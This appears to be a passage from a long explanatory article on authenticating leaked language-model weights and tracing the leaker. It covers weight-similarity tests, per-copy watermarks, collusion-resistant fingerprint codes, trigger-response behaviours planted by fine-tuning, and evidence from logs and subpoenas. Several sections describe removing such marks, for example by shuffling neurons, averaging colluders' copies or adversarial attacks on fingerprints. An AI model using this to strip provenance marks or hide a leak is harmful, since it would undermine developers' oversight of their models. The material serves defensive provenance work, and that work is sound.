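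Many models also come with separate program files. In May 2026 somebody copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, and published a fake version under a similar name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that one of the fake's program files downloaded software that steals information from Windows computers. The fake had more than 200,000 downloads and, according to The Hacker News (2026), reached Hugging Face's trending list before the site disabled access.

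Malware is easier to pass off as a leaked model than as an official release, because people expect a leak to come from an anonymous uploader and have no official page to compare it with. An investigator should therefore inspect the weights before running anything, and then run the model only on a machine that is disconnected from the network and holds nothing valuable.

### Comparing the weights

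Comparing the file's weights one by one with those of a known model gives much stronger evidence. The usual measure is cosine similarity. The investigator multiplies each weight in one list by the weight at the same position in the other, adds up the products, and divides the total by both lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Identical lists score 1.

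Take the three weights from the earlier quantisation example, 0.4137, −0.2291 and 0.0562, and their rounded versions, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1:

- The products add up to 0.2169.
- The lengths are 0.4762 and 0.4583, which multiply to 0.2182.
- The score is 0.2169 / 0.2182, or about 0.994.

Unrelated lists score close to 0 because the positive and negative products mostly cancel. For lists of *n* random values, the score is typically within about 1/√*n* of zero. With a million values that is 0.001, so a score of 0.1 is a hundred times the typical deviation. A deviation of at least six times the typical size occurs by chance only about twice in a billion tries. Even a score of 0.1 is therefore very strong evidence that one model derives from the other or that both share an ancestor.

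The calculation assumes that the values scatter evenly around zero. Some small parts of a model, such as the factors that rescale its signals between layers, are mostly positive and can score high even for unrelated models. Investigators therefore use large blocks of weights and also score models they know to be unrelated, for comparison.

Quantisation barely lowers the score, because it rounds some weights up and others down by small amounts. If the rounding errors are typically 6% of the size of the weights, the score falls to about 0.998. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B and the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. They first had to convert the packed values back into ordinary numbers and undo the conversion software's reordering of some rows of the weights. If they had left those rows reordered, the positions would not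 have lined up, and those parts of the copy would have looked unrelated to the original.

Light fine-tuning can lower the score even less. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its parent. The comparison is therefore much better at identifying a copy's parent than at showing how someone changed the copy. At 4 bits, Bin Adil and Aamir's software cannot reliably tell a rounded copy from a lightly fine-tuned one.

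A careful leaker can defeat the simple comparison by shuffling the model's neurons, the small units that make up each layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which multiply the input by 3 and by 1. The next layer multiplies their results by 2 and 5 and adds them, giving 11 times the input. If the leaker swaps the two neurons and also swaps the 2 and the 5, the model still gives 11 times the input. But the layer's weights have changed from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so their cosine similarity to the original is 0.6 instead of 1. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a random shuffle brings the similarity close to zero.

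### How often lineage tests are wrong

A lineage test can lead to a false accusation, so its false positive rate matters as much as the number of relatives it finds. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses shuffling to measure that rate. If two models started from separate random values, the first neuron in one has no particular connection to the first neuron in the other, so the original order should fit no better than a shuffled one. The Stanford team paired each neuron with its closest counterpart in the other model and measured how well the pairs followed the original order. They then calculated a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would fit at least this well.

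Researchers tested 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion version of Llama, 210 pairs in all. Their main test found all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's standard number format to represent (below about 10^−307). One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its Llama 2 starting point. The investigator sets the false positive rate by choosing a cutoff. A cutoff of 5% would flag about one unrelated pair in twenty, but a cutoff of one in a billion would still have caught every related pair.

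Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data by the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and compared them at four stages of training. Tests of this kind gave p-values from 0.06 to 0.93, all above the 5% threshold. The tests therefore detect shared starting weights, not similar training. They cannot detect distillation, because the imitating model starts from its own weights.

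The team designed a more robust test for cases where the leaker has shuffled the model's neurons. It runs text through both models and matches their neurons twice, each time using a different set of internal signals. Any shuffle must reorder both sets in the same way, so the two matchings agree if the models are related. The test still worked after the team replaced part of a layer with a version retrained from scratch. Its false positive rate is less certain because no proof guarantees it. Scores for the 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. One of the four scores from comparing the two near-identical models was 0.027, which is a false positive at the 5% cutoff but far from the scores of related pairs.

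The team's main test also linked miqu to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, again with a p-value too small to represent. Two unrelated models of the same size had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. The result confirmed Mensch's statement that miqu derived from Llama 2, but it could not show that Mistral had done the retraining.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested their software on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent model. The software picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. It also scored 107 unrelated pairs, and the highest score was 0.66, below the 0.90 needed to report a match. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.94. Zero false matches in 107 pairs is still compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 3%. The software missed SOLAR's parent because it cannot yet compare models with different numbers of layers.

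For a model with 7 billion weights, the software reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of the full 15 gigabytes, so an investigator can test a suspicious upload without downloading all of it. The scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection.

### Comparing answers with a public service

If the suspected model is available only through a website or programming interface, the investigator has no weights to compare with the leaked file. They can send the same requests to the service and the leaked model, but differences in the answers are hard to interpret. The conversions of miqu showed that even two copies of one model soon produce different text. The developer may also have changed the model behind the service or added hidden instructions.

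Similar answers can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that next-token predictions differed more between Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, than between two independently trained models.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more careful method that also needs only the ability to send requests. It tests whether the suspect model resembles its proposed parent more closely than other models do, and corrects for the number of comparisons to keep the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%. That threshold is normal in research but a poor basis for an accusation, since up to five in every hundred unrelated models could be wrongly flagged.

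A developer can make identification easier by planting an ownership fingerprint before any leak. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) fine-tuned four models on 100 ordinary news texts each. A model that has memorised a text assigns it a higher probability than slightly reworded versions. The researchers measured this difference and compared it with the difference in a second model trained on similar texts. With the threshold set so that at most 5% of unfamiliar texts would count as memorised, the method recognised 97% to 100% of the planted texts.

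These rates apply to single texts. An unrelated model should test positive on about five of the 100 texts and a copy on nearly all of them, so a conclusion about the whole model is much more reliable than a result for one text. The method requires the probabilities behind a model's answers, which a public service may hide but anyone running a leaked file can read. Only the developer can run the check, because nobody else knows the texts.

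### The alleged "numbat" checkpoint

By 1 November 2026 an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, had posted what they described as an unreleased Anthropic model. *numbat*, the upload's description page, presented it as a checkpoint from "Anthropic's next Mythos-class training run", taken before the run had finished. The model supposedly had about 14 trillion weights, stored in 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes, but Hugging Face counted 6.8 trillion weights.

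The storage format can explain that gap. burner22 wrote that the weights were in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chipmaker Nvidia. NVFP4 packs two weights into each byte and adds a one-byte scale for every 16 weights, as in *Inkling mini nvfp4*, a small model in the same format. Sixteen weights therefore take up nine bytes, so 7.72 trillion bytes can hold about 13.7 trillion weights, which fits burner22's figure.

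Hugging Face counts the entries listed in each file's header, so a byte that holds two weights counts once. The packed weights would fill about 6.86 trillion bytes, close to the site's count of 6.8 trillion. Both totals would match if the files also held about 80 billion weights at 16 bits, a precision developers often use for the more sensitive parts of a model.

If Hugging Face had also counted the scales, its total would have been more than 7.6 trillion. The numbers agree only if the site leaves the scales out or if some files were missing when it counted. Either is possible, and burner22 did tell users that files were still uploading. The site also labelled the model "8-bit precision", but this doesn't show that the model is 8-bit, because NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, an official 4-bit model, has the same label.

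The gap is therefore not evidence of a fake, but a fake can also have consistent file sizes. As a joke, a user called tsfrm published *vacuum-16t*, a model whose 16.5 trillion weights are all zero. Its files total 8.25 terabytes, but the uploader sent only about 692 kilobytes because Hugging Face's system transfers identical blocks of data only once. *leviathan-19t* repeated the joke with 19 trillion zeros. Both models' files satisfy the format's rules. Random numbers would look more convincing. A forger would have to send all 7.72 terabytes because random numbers don't repeat, but that would take only about 17 hours at a gigabit per second.

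burner22 also argued that the files were "self-consistent", for example because every block of weights decoded correctly. Any program that writes the format properly produces such files, whatever numbers it puts in them. cyijun2k's random model is in the same format.

The codename is no better as evidence. burner22 pointed out that a comment in the leaked Claude Code source mentions removing a section "when we launch numbat". The comment is real, but tens of thousands of people had copied that code seven months earlier, so a forger could easily have found the name there.

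One reason to doubt the upload is burner22's claim that Anthropic's evaluation team had converted the checkpoint to NVFP4 to run it on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Nvidia created NVFP4 for its own chips, and *Inkling mini nvfp4* lists Nvidia's Blackwell generation as a requirement. Anthropic could have written software to use the format on Amazon's chips, but that would have been an odd choice.

Another claim is that parts of the files match randomly generated numbers. How much this proves depends on what "match" means. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If somebody found the seed and reproduced part of a file exactly, that part would be fake. If the numbers only look random, the evidence is weaker, because trained weights can also look random when listed one by one. A better test would be to look for patterns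 across whole rows and columns, which training creates and a random-number generator doesn't.

Few people could test the model by running it, since holding the weights in memory takes about 85 Trainium2 chips by burner22's estimate. Poor answers would not have shown that the model was fake, because burner22 had warned that it lacked the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The suggested loading method also used a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets code from the upload run on the user's computer. There is no evidence that this code was malicious, but an investigator can read the weights without it.

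Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed or denied that the files are its own, and no public test has settled the question. The upload is most likely a fake, because burner22 offered no evidence that would be hard to forge, and faking a leak is much easier than stealing a leading model.

### What a denial or silence is worth

When only the developer has a reference copy, outsiders can expose some fakes but cannot confirm a genuine leak. By comparing a file with published models, they may find that it is one of them under a new name. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that in June 2024 a project called Llama3-V was found to be largely a copy of another open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A file that matches no published model could be a secret model, an unknown company's work or random numbers. The developer can check by comparing the file with its own checkpoints.

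Confirmation from the developer, as with miqu, is strong evidence that a file is genuine. A denial is weaker evidence, since a company whose model had leaked might want people to think the file was worthless. But a false denial is risky, because employees would know the truth and an official release could later match the file.

It also matters who made a statement about a leak. After the Claude Code leak, people shared a screenshot online of a fake Anthropic blog post that described the whole leak as an April Fools' joke. According to Thompson's *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code Was NOT An April Fools'*, the fact-checking site Lead Stories asked Anthropic, which replied on 2 April that the release had included real source code.

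A company's denial may not end a dispute over where its model came from. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, with Qwen2.5-14B from its rival Alibaba. They measured how the spread of the weights varied from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Unrelated models typically reach 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure, so the result was less striking than a cosine similarity of 0.927 would have been. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat it.

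A developer's silence is very weak evidence of whether a supposedly leaked file is genuine. The developer may ignore a fake because answering would give it publicity, or say nothing about a real leak because confirming it would encourage more downloads. Some companies may prefer never to comment, because if they denied every fake, people would take their silence about any other file as an admission.

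A developer that denies a leaked file is genuine could let an independent auditor check the denial without handing over the model. Bin Adil and Aamir's software stores only about 1.5 megabytes of samples from each model, and the auditor could compare these with the same positions in the leaked file. A match would show that the file was genuine, but a mismatch would be less conclusive because the auditor would have to trust that the developer had sampled the right model.

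## Finding which recipient's copy leaked

The Halden engineer could show that the leaked file was her company's model, but twelve universities held identical copies, so she could not tell whose had leaked. A developer can avoid this problem in four ways, each of which it has to prepare before sending out any copies. It can record who received which file, for example by using personal download links. It can put a tag, such as a serial number, in the packaging around the weights. It can hide a different mark in each copy's weights, either in their order or in their values. Or it can train each copy to give a secret, unusual answer to certain requests, which is called a planted behaviour.

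| Method | After format conversion | After quantisation | After fine-tuning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery records and personal links | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Show who had a copy, and whose copy leaked only if the link leaks too |
| Tag in the packaging | Usually gone | Usually gone | Usually gone | Anyone can delete or replace it |
| Order of the neurons | Survives if the investigator undoes the converter's own reordering | Survives at 3 bits | Survives | Anyone can reorder again |
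| Small changes to chosen weights | Survives | Survives if each bit uses enough weights | Survives light training | Recipients can compare copies |
| Planted behaviours | Survive | Mixed results | Weaken, and sometimes vanish | Further training and filtering |

### Records and tags

A developer can use delivery records to narrow down the source of a leak by elimination. It can contact each of five recipients, but not each of a thousand. A personal download link points to one recipient only if it leaks along with the weights, as it did in the LLaMA torrent. The records are more useful if the developer sends different versions of the model to different groups, because it can then rule out everyone who didn't receive the leaked version.

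The safetensors format allows free text in its header, so a developer can write a different serial number into each recipient's file with almost no effort and without changing the weights. Each file then has its own checksum, which an investigator can look up in a list of the files sent out. This would work if the leaker reposted the files unaltered.

The tag disappears when somebody rewrites the file. Software that quantises a model, converts it to another format or saves a fine-tuned version normally copies the numbers but writes a new header. A leaker who knows about the tag can delete it in seconds. If they have seen another recipient's serial number, they can substitute it and cause a false accusation.

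### Marks in the order of the neurons

The weights stay in the file through all of these changes, so they are a better place for a mark. The simplest mark is the order of the neurons, because shuffling them doesn't change the model's output, as the two-neuron example in the previous section showed. The developer can send one recipient the original order and another the swapped order. Two neurons can distinguish only two recipients, but four can be arranged in 24 orders, and a real layer has thousands of neurons.

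*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria, turned this into a working scheme seven months after the LLaMA leak. The scheme numbers 256 possible orders for the weights in each marked part of the model. A recipient's identifier is a list of these numbers, one per marked part (64 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA). To read the mark, the owner tries the original weights of each part in all 256 orders and notes which order comes closest to the leaked file. If eight of the 64 numbers match a recipient's list, the probability of a coincidence is about one in 100 million.

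In tests, the researchers recovered every number from the marks after fine-tuning and after setting the smallest half of the weights to zero, though they tried only one fine-tuned model. After rounding to 3 bits, a quick reading of only 100 rows of each block recovered 72% of the numbers, and a full reading, which took about 20 minutes, recovered all of them. Marking the 7-billion-parameter model took 3.5 seconds on ordinary processors. The reordered model predicted a different next token about 0.2% of the time, because changing the order slightly changes how computers round intermediate results.

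Anyone who knows the method can shuffle the neurons again without harming the model, which removes the mark. The owner could still recognise the model, as Fernandez and colleagues point out, but would no longer know who leaked it. They suggest combining the reordering with other changes that cancel out, such as multiplying some weights by a factor and dividing the weights they feed into by the same factor. A leaker who knows all of these changes can still remove the whole mark, but finding only some of them leaves the rest of it in place.

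### Codewords in the weights

The developer can instead change the values of the weights. It gives each recipient a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s, and shifts chosen weights by tiny amounts to encode it. Quantisation would erase most of the shifts, so each bit needs many weights. Suppose the developer uses 10,000 weights for each bit and assigns each weight a secret plus or minus sign. It writes a 1 by moving each of that bit's weights by 0.002 in the direction of its sign, and a 0 by moving them the same amount in the opposite direction.

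To read the bit, the investigator subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones, multiplies each difference by the sign assigned to that weight, and takes the average. An average near 0.002 means the bit is 1, and one near −0.002 means it is 0. If the leaker has rounded the weights to steps of 0.1, each weight is typically off by 0.029, much more than the 0.002 shift. But the errors go both ways, so over 10,000 weights their average is only about 0.0003.

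The shift still adds up across the weights. It pushes about one weight in fifty onto a different step, and 200 weights that each move by 0.1 change the total as much as 10,000 that each move by 0.002. The signal is therefore about seven times as large as the noise.

Light fine-tuning harms the mark less than this rounding does, because its changes are unrelated to the secret signs. Shuffling the neurons is a greater problem, since the investigator would look for the mark in the wrong places. The investigator can first restore the original order by matching each neuron to its closest counterpart in the original model. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) makes this easier by building the marks on quantities that reordering doesn't change.

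A 64-bit codeword would use 640,000 weights, or about one in 20,000 in a model with 13 billion. The investigator would misread some bits if the developer used fewer weights per bit or the leaker altered the file more heavily. With about 340 weights per bit, the rounding in this example would cause errors in roughly one bit in ten.

Suppose that happens to a developer with 1,000 recipients, each with a random 64-bit codeword. The leaker's codeword should differ from the reading in about 6 bits, and everyone else's in about 32. The developer decides in advance to accuse a recipient only if at most 12 bits differ. The two possible errors then have these probabilities:

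- An innocent recipient's codeword matches the reading no better than 64 coin tosses would. About 4.2 trillion of the 2^64 possible strings lie within 12 bits of the reading, so one innocent recipient matches with a probability of about one in 4.4 million. The chance that any of the 999 does is about 2 in 10,000.
- The leaker escapes if the investigator misreads 13 or more of the 64 bits, which happens about 1 time in 100.

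The developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If it lowers the limit to 10 bits, the chance of a false match falls to about 1 in 100,000, but the leaker goes undetected about 1 time in 20.

### Recipients who compare their copies

These figures assume that the leaker had only one copy. Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, describe how recipients who work together can compare their copies, find where the copies differ, and alter the marks there. ("Fingerprint" in this older literature means a per-copy mark.)

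In the example, two random codewords differ in about 32 of the 64 bits. If the two recipients take each of these bits at random from one copy or the other, the mixture differs from each of their codewords by about 16 bits, which is over the limit of 12. Even with no reading errors, the developer would catch at least one of them only about 30% of the time. If it also misreads one bit in ten, the distance grows to about 19 bits and the chance falls to about 6%. Raising the limit to 20 would not solve the problem, because about two innocent recipients would match on average.

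Longer codewords would help against two colluders, because each still agrees with the mixture more often than an innocent recipient does. Three colluders can avoid this by choosing, wherever their copies differ, the value that only one of them has. All three agree on a quarter of the bits, which they leave alone, and each holds the chosen value on a third of the rest. Each therefore agrees with the mixture on 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 of the bits, the same as an innocent recipient, so counting matching bits cannot catch them, however long the codeword is.

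Cryptographers were working on this problem, known as traitor tracing, long before any language model leaked. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) proposed a way to find the source of leaks when a provider gives sensitive data to many people. A typical case was pay television, where customers could clone the decoders that unlocked the broadcast. Under the scheme, each decoder would contain its own selection of keys, and the company would accuse the customer whose selection best matched the keys in a pirate decoder.

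According to Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, the simplest version needs 4*c* variants of each key to resist *c* colluders. For three colluders among 1,000 customers, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation, it needs 12 variants of each of about 80 keys. The scheme assumes that pirates can only use keys they already hold. That is reasonable for cryptographic keys, which are practically impossible to guess, but people with two copies of a model can average the weights and get values that neither copy contained.

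Boneh and Shaw avoided this difficulty by using marks with only two possible values. Where copies differ, the colluders then hold both values, and making a mark unreadable doesn't help them because the owner can count it as either. But the length of the code grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, gave a code whose length grows only with the square, and proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

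Tardos's idea was to make the bits unequal. Before handing out codewords, the developer chooses a separate probability for each position, often close to 0 or 1. At one position perhaps 10% of recipients get a 1, and at another 90% do. Wherever the leaked copy has a 1, the developer updates every recipient's score:

| Share of recipients with a 1 | Change for a recipient with a 1 | Change for a recipient with a 0 |
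|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3 | −1/3 |
| 50% | +1 | −1 |
| 90% | +1/3 | −3 |

An innocent recipient's score averages about zero, because 10% of +3 cancels 90% of −1/3. The three colluders who always choose the rarer value still have a combined score of zero on average at the 50% positions. But at the 10% positions, they often have to leave in a 1 that few others hold, and at the 90% positions, they usually all have a 1 and cannot tell that there is a mark. In both cases their combined score rises by about 0.58 per position on average, so over thousands of positions at least one of them stands out.

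Blayer and Tassa give the length of Tardos's code as 100 × *c*² × ln(*n*/ε), with the logarithm rounded up, where *c* is the number of colluders, *n* is the number of recipients and ε is the accepted chance of accusing any innocent recipient. For three colluders, 1,000 recipients and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation, ln(1,000,000) rounds up to 14, so the codeword needs 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits. The developer accuses anyone whose score exceeds 840, while an innocent recipient's score typically stays within about 112 of zero.

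The 12,600-bit figure is approximate for so few colluders. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues say in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that Tardos proved the result only for seven or more, though Blayer and Tassa state it without that limit. For seven colluders, the formula gives 68,600 bits.

Tardos's code is also longer than it needs to be. Blayer and Tassa proved that codes about four times shorter are enough and found in simulations that codes at least 16 times shorter usually work. Škorić and colleagues put the reduction at about five times for typical uses. Part of the reduction comes from accepting a high chance of failing to identify the colluders. That suits a film distributor because pirates tend to leak again, but a developer whose weights leak once may never get another chance to identify the source.

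Models have plenty of room for such codes. Škorić and colleagues report that a typical system can hide about seven bits in a minute of video, so 12,600 bits would need a 30-hour film. In the example above, the same number of bits would take up 126 million weights, about 1% of a 13-billion-weight model. However, people who leak weights can disturb all of the marks at once by rounding or retraining the model. The formula assumes that colluders leave the marks alone wherever their copies agree, so a developer would need a longer code than it gives.

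### Planted behaviours

The developer can't check the weights for marks when somebody runs a leaked model as a paid service and keeps the file private. Planted behaviours are designed for this situation. Before delivery, the developer fine-tunes the copy on secret pairs of requests and responses, and later sends those requests to the suspect model to see whether it gives the matching responses.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 request-response pairs in a Llama model with 8 billion weights without a significant loss of quality. Earlier methods that also used natural-looking requests noticeably reduced quality beyond 256 pairs. The requests were ordinary English, and each response was a word that was plausible but not likely under the model's predictions. When the team planted 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned the model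 on other data, more than 60% of the pairs survived.

The team also gave a formula for the risk of a false match. By design, a model without the planted pairs should give each secret response at most a third of the time. If the owner tests 100 pairs and claims the model only when more than 60 match, the probability of a false match is below one in a million. The owner also needs many pairs because each should be expected to work only once. Showing a pair to prove a claim reveals it, and a dishonest service can then block it.

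To identify a recipient, Nasery and colleagues give each copy a random selection of the pairs. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, each pair went into about 24% of them. Three colluders who ran their copies side by side could spot a planted response whenever the copies disagreed. But with 2,048 pairs, all three copies would share about 29, which the colluders could not detect by comparing outputs. An innocent recipient's copy would contain about 7 of those 29. The owner identified at least one colluder almost every time, as long as there were more than about 2,000 pairs, or 500 per copy.

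The team's guarantee requires about 25 times as many pairs for four colluders as for three, and about 770 times as many for five. They argue that large groups are unlikely because answering each request with five models costs five times as much as using one. That is a good argument about colluders who run a service, but it does not apply to those who merge their copies into one file and leak it.

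*BlackCATT* (2026) tested that kind of collusion in federated learning, where several parties train a model together and each receives a copy. Planting a different behaviour in each copy was not enough alone to trace colluders who averaged their weights. Simulating such averaging during training worked better, and remained mostly effective when the colluders instead took whole layers from different copies. A participant could also leak a copy from earlier in training, which would perform slightly worse but be less well protected.

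Fine-tuning a separate copy for each recipient also takes time. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) avoids this for models that send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. The developer trains a set of small add-ons once, and each add-on makes the model send text with a secret phrase to a particular expert. A recipient's codeword has 16 positions, each with four possible values, and the developer builds the copy by adding the 16 matching add-ons to the weights. Across five models, Liu, Shin and Wang identified up to 100% of copies from the weights and at least 98.8% from the answers alone.

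Their codewords follow Tardos's approach, but a codeword of the standard length holds only 32 bits of information. That is enough to give billions of recipients different codewords, though the code is far shorter than Tardos's guarantee against colluders requires. Liu and colleagues say the method resists averaging by groups up to a size that depends on the code's length and the number of recipients.

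Studies differ on how well planted behaviours survive changes to a model. In *EmbTracker*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) also gave each participant in federated learning a copy with its own behaviour. They report success rates near 100% and say the marks resisted fine-tuning, quantisation and the removal of small weights. But in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that the same kinds of change often reduced detection of fixed request–response pairs to zero. The pairs they tested were planted to prove ownership, some of them by Nasery and colleagues' method.

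Gloaguen and colleagues instead taught the model to favour certain words whenever it writes in French. One answer is not enough to prove the bias, but it becomes clear over many. Using up to 1,000 requests, they detected it in all 25 ordinary and 5 hostile scenarios they tried. The published method is a fingerprint for proving ownership. To trace a leak, a developer could presumably give each recipient's copy a different set of favoured words, but the team did not test that.

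Further training can also gradually erase a behaviour. In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a model forget its answers to 100 obscure questions and used the gaps as an ownership fingerprint. They detected the fingerprint every time at first, but the detection rate fell to between 55% and 61% after 5,000 steps of further training and to about 20% after 20,000. In one merging test, they detected 89% of the gaps when the marked model made up 30% of the mixture, but only 11% when it made up 20%.

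A determined attacker can do more damage. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks that defeated most existing methods almost every time, with little loss of quality. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), an attacker who knew the secret requests could escape detection completely, but nearly all suspect models remained detectable when the attacker knew only the general method.

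Some of these failures matter less after a weight leak, because an investigator who has the leaked file can run it privately, where nobody filters the requests. Only changes to the weights can then hide the behaviour. A service can refuse strange-looking requests, and some older methods use very strange ones. Xu and colleagues, whose *EverTracer* fingerprint uses ordinary news texts, used a small language model to measure how unexpected various requests were. One older method's requests scored more than 30 times as high as normal ones.

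### False accusations and forged evidence

Škorić and colleagues regard accusing an innocent person as the most important error, because unless it is extremely rare, every accusation becomes doubtful. The 2-in-10,000 risk is for one file. A developer that checked 100 suspicious files against the same list of 1,000 recipients would have about a 2% chance of at least one false match, so developers that plan to test many files should set a stricter limit.

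The risk also depends on whether every copy was marked. If a Halden employee leaked an unmarked copy from the company's own servers, the investigator would read random bits, which would probably match no codeword but might match a university's. Halden can reduce this risk by assigning codewords to its own servers and its cloud company too.

Colluders can also make a mixture that happens to resemble an innocent recipient's copy, and schemes designed to prevent this sometimes fail. Yan and Wu's *An Attack on A Traitor Tracing Scheme* presents a pirate decoder that could frame innocent customers, breaking a 1999 method that experts had believed could catch every traitor without accusing an innocent user.

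The hardest problem is that the developer making the accusation usually holds all the evidence. A developer that knows every codeword can put any recipient's mark in a copy, post it anonymously and then accuse that recipient of leaking it. Even when the developer is honest, an accused recipient can claim to have been framed this way, and the mark alone cannot disprove it. Planted behaviours have a similar weakness, since an owner could look for unusual answers that a model already gives and claim to have planted them. Nasery and colleagues cite earlier work on owners who falsely claim other people's models.

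A simple precaution is for the developer to deposit the list of codewords or secret requests with an outside party before sending out any copies. The developer then cannot invent a match, but it could still leak a marked copy itself. Asymmetric fingerprinting addresses this by using cryptography to deliver a marked copy that the developer never sees in full, so the developer could not have made a leaked copy that carries that mark.

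Such methods used to require sending much more data than the file itself, which would be a serious drawback for weights that run to terabytes. *Communication optimal Tardos based asymmetric fingerprinting* describes a scheme whose overhead becomes negligible for large files. It was designed for media such as video and would need further work to adapt to model weights.

### Do developers mark their copies?

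No developer appears to have said publicly that it marks every copy it hands out. Mistral's remark that the miqu file was "watermarked" comes closest, but it could refer to an ownership fingerprint. Liu and colleagues assume that owners mark each copy before delivery because their method requires it, but they do not report that any owner does.

Within weeks of the LLaMA leak, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, suggested in its newsletter that AI developers could follow the film industry, which marks the preview copies it sends to critics. The center added that there were not yet good ways to share models securely.

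Fernandez and colleagues could mark a model in seconds, so the time marking takes no longer explains the lack of announcements. Developers may be marking copies without saying so, because a leaker who knows that a mark exists is more likely to look for it. But secrecy gives up one of the main benefits of marking. Boneh and Shaw argued that the threat of being traced would deter people from releasing copies, and it can only deter recipients who know about it. A developer could announce that every copy carries a mark while keeping the method and the codewords secret.

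## Getting from a copy or an account to a person

A per-copy mark or a personal download link identifies, at best, the recipient of a copy, which is usually an organisation. A company that runs a model on its own computers may let hundreds of staff read the file, and any of them could have copied it. Even a restricted release can reach many people. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies in April 2026, but David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at those companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026). Even 2,000 people would average 50 per company.

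Logs usually record accounts, which may not identify the people using them. Colleagues share passwords, thieves steal them, and some accounts belong to automated programs. An investigator therefore has to combine several records until only one person fits them all.

Different parties hold these records, so the developer often needs their help or a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. These are the usual steps in the United States:

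| Record | Who holds it | How an investigator gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Download and access logs | The developer for its own servers, the recipient for its copy, a cloud company for rented machines | The developer reads its own logs, and needs consent, a contract that allows inspection or a subpoena for the rest |
| Work laptops and network records | The employer | The employer can normally inspect them without going to court |
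| Personal devices | The suspect | Police need consent or a search warrant, and in a lawsuit a judge can order an inspection |
| Badge scans and camera footage | The employer or the building's owner | Consent or a subpoena |
| The uploader's account details | The hosting site | A subpoena for the name, email address and login records, and a search warrant for private messages |
| The internet address of a torrent's first uploader | Anyone who connected early enough | No legal step for the address, but a subpoena to the internet provider for the subscriber's name |

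### Logs, devices and buildings

If Halden had marked its copies, it might have traced its leak to one of the twelve universities, where thirty people shared one account on the server. Whenever that account opened the weights, the university's log would record it without naming the person. The log should also give the time and the computer's internet address, and network records might show how much data went to that computer.

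Suppose 26 gigabytes, the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight, went to an office desktop at 11 p.m. a week before the leak. The desktop's records could show who had logged in and whether anyone had plugged in a USB drive or run software for quantising models.

The size of weight files helps an investigator, because few office jobs involve moving 26 gigabytes at once. But such transfers may be routine in a research group that works with models, and the records may not go back far enough to cover all of them.

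Finding the leaked file on somebody's computer proves little once the leak is public, because thousands of people may have downloaded it. It is strong evidence only if the file was there before the upload. Computers record when a file appeared, but a user can change that record, so an investigator would also look for backups or other traces from the same date.

Building records can place a person near the computer. However, a door log shows only which badge was used, and someone else could have been carrying it. Camera footage is harder to fake, but many companies delete it after a few weeks.

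### Hosting sites and torrents

When weights appear on a public site, an investigator can also start with the uploader. Hugging Face would have had the email address behind the miqudev account, and probably the times and internet addresses of its logins. 4chan lets people post without an account, so it could have supplied little about llamanon beyond an internet address. Nobody has reported that Mistral or Meta asked the sites for this information.

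Sites rarely give out data about an uploader on request. A copyright owner can get a subpoena from a US court clerk without suing anyone, if it swears that it will use the uploader's identity only to protect its copyright. To get one, Meta would have had to claim that copyright covers weights, which is unsettled. A developer relying on trade-secret law can instead sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the site. Prosecutors can also use subpoenas, and can require a site to preserve its records for 90 days in the meantime.

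Tracing a copy or an account may yield only a throwaway email address and the internet address of a VPN, a service that passes on its customers' traffic under its own address.

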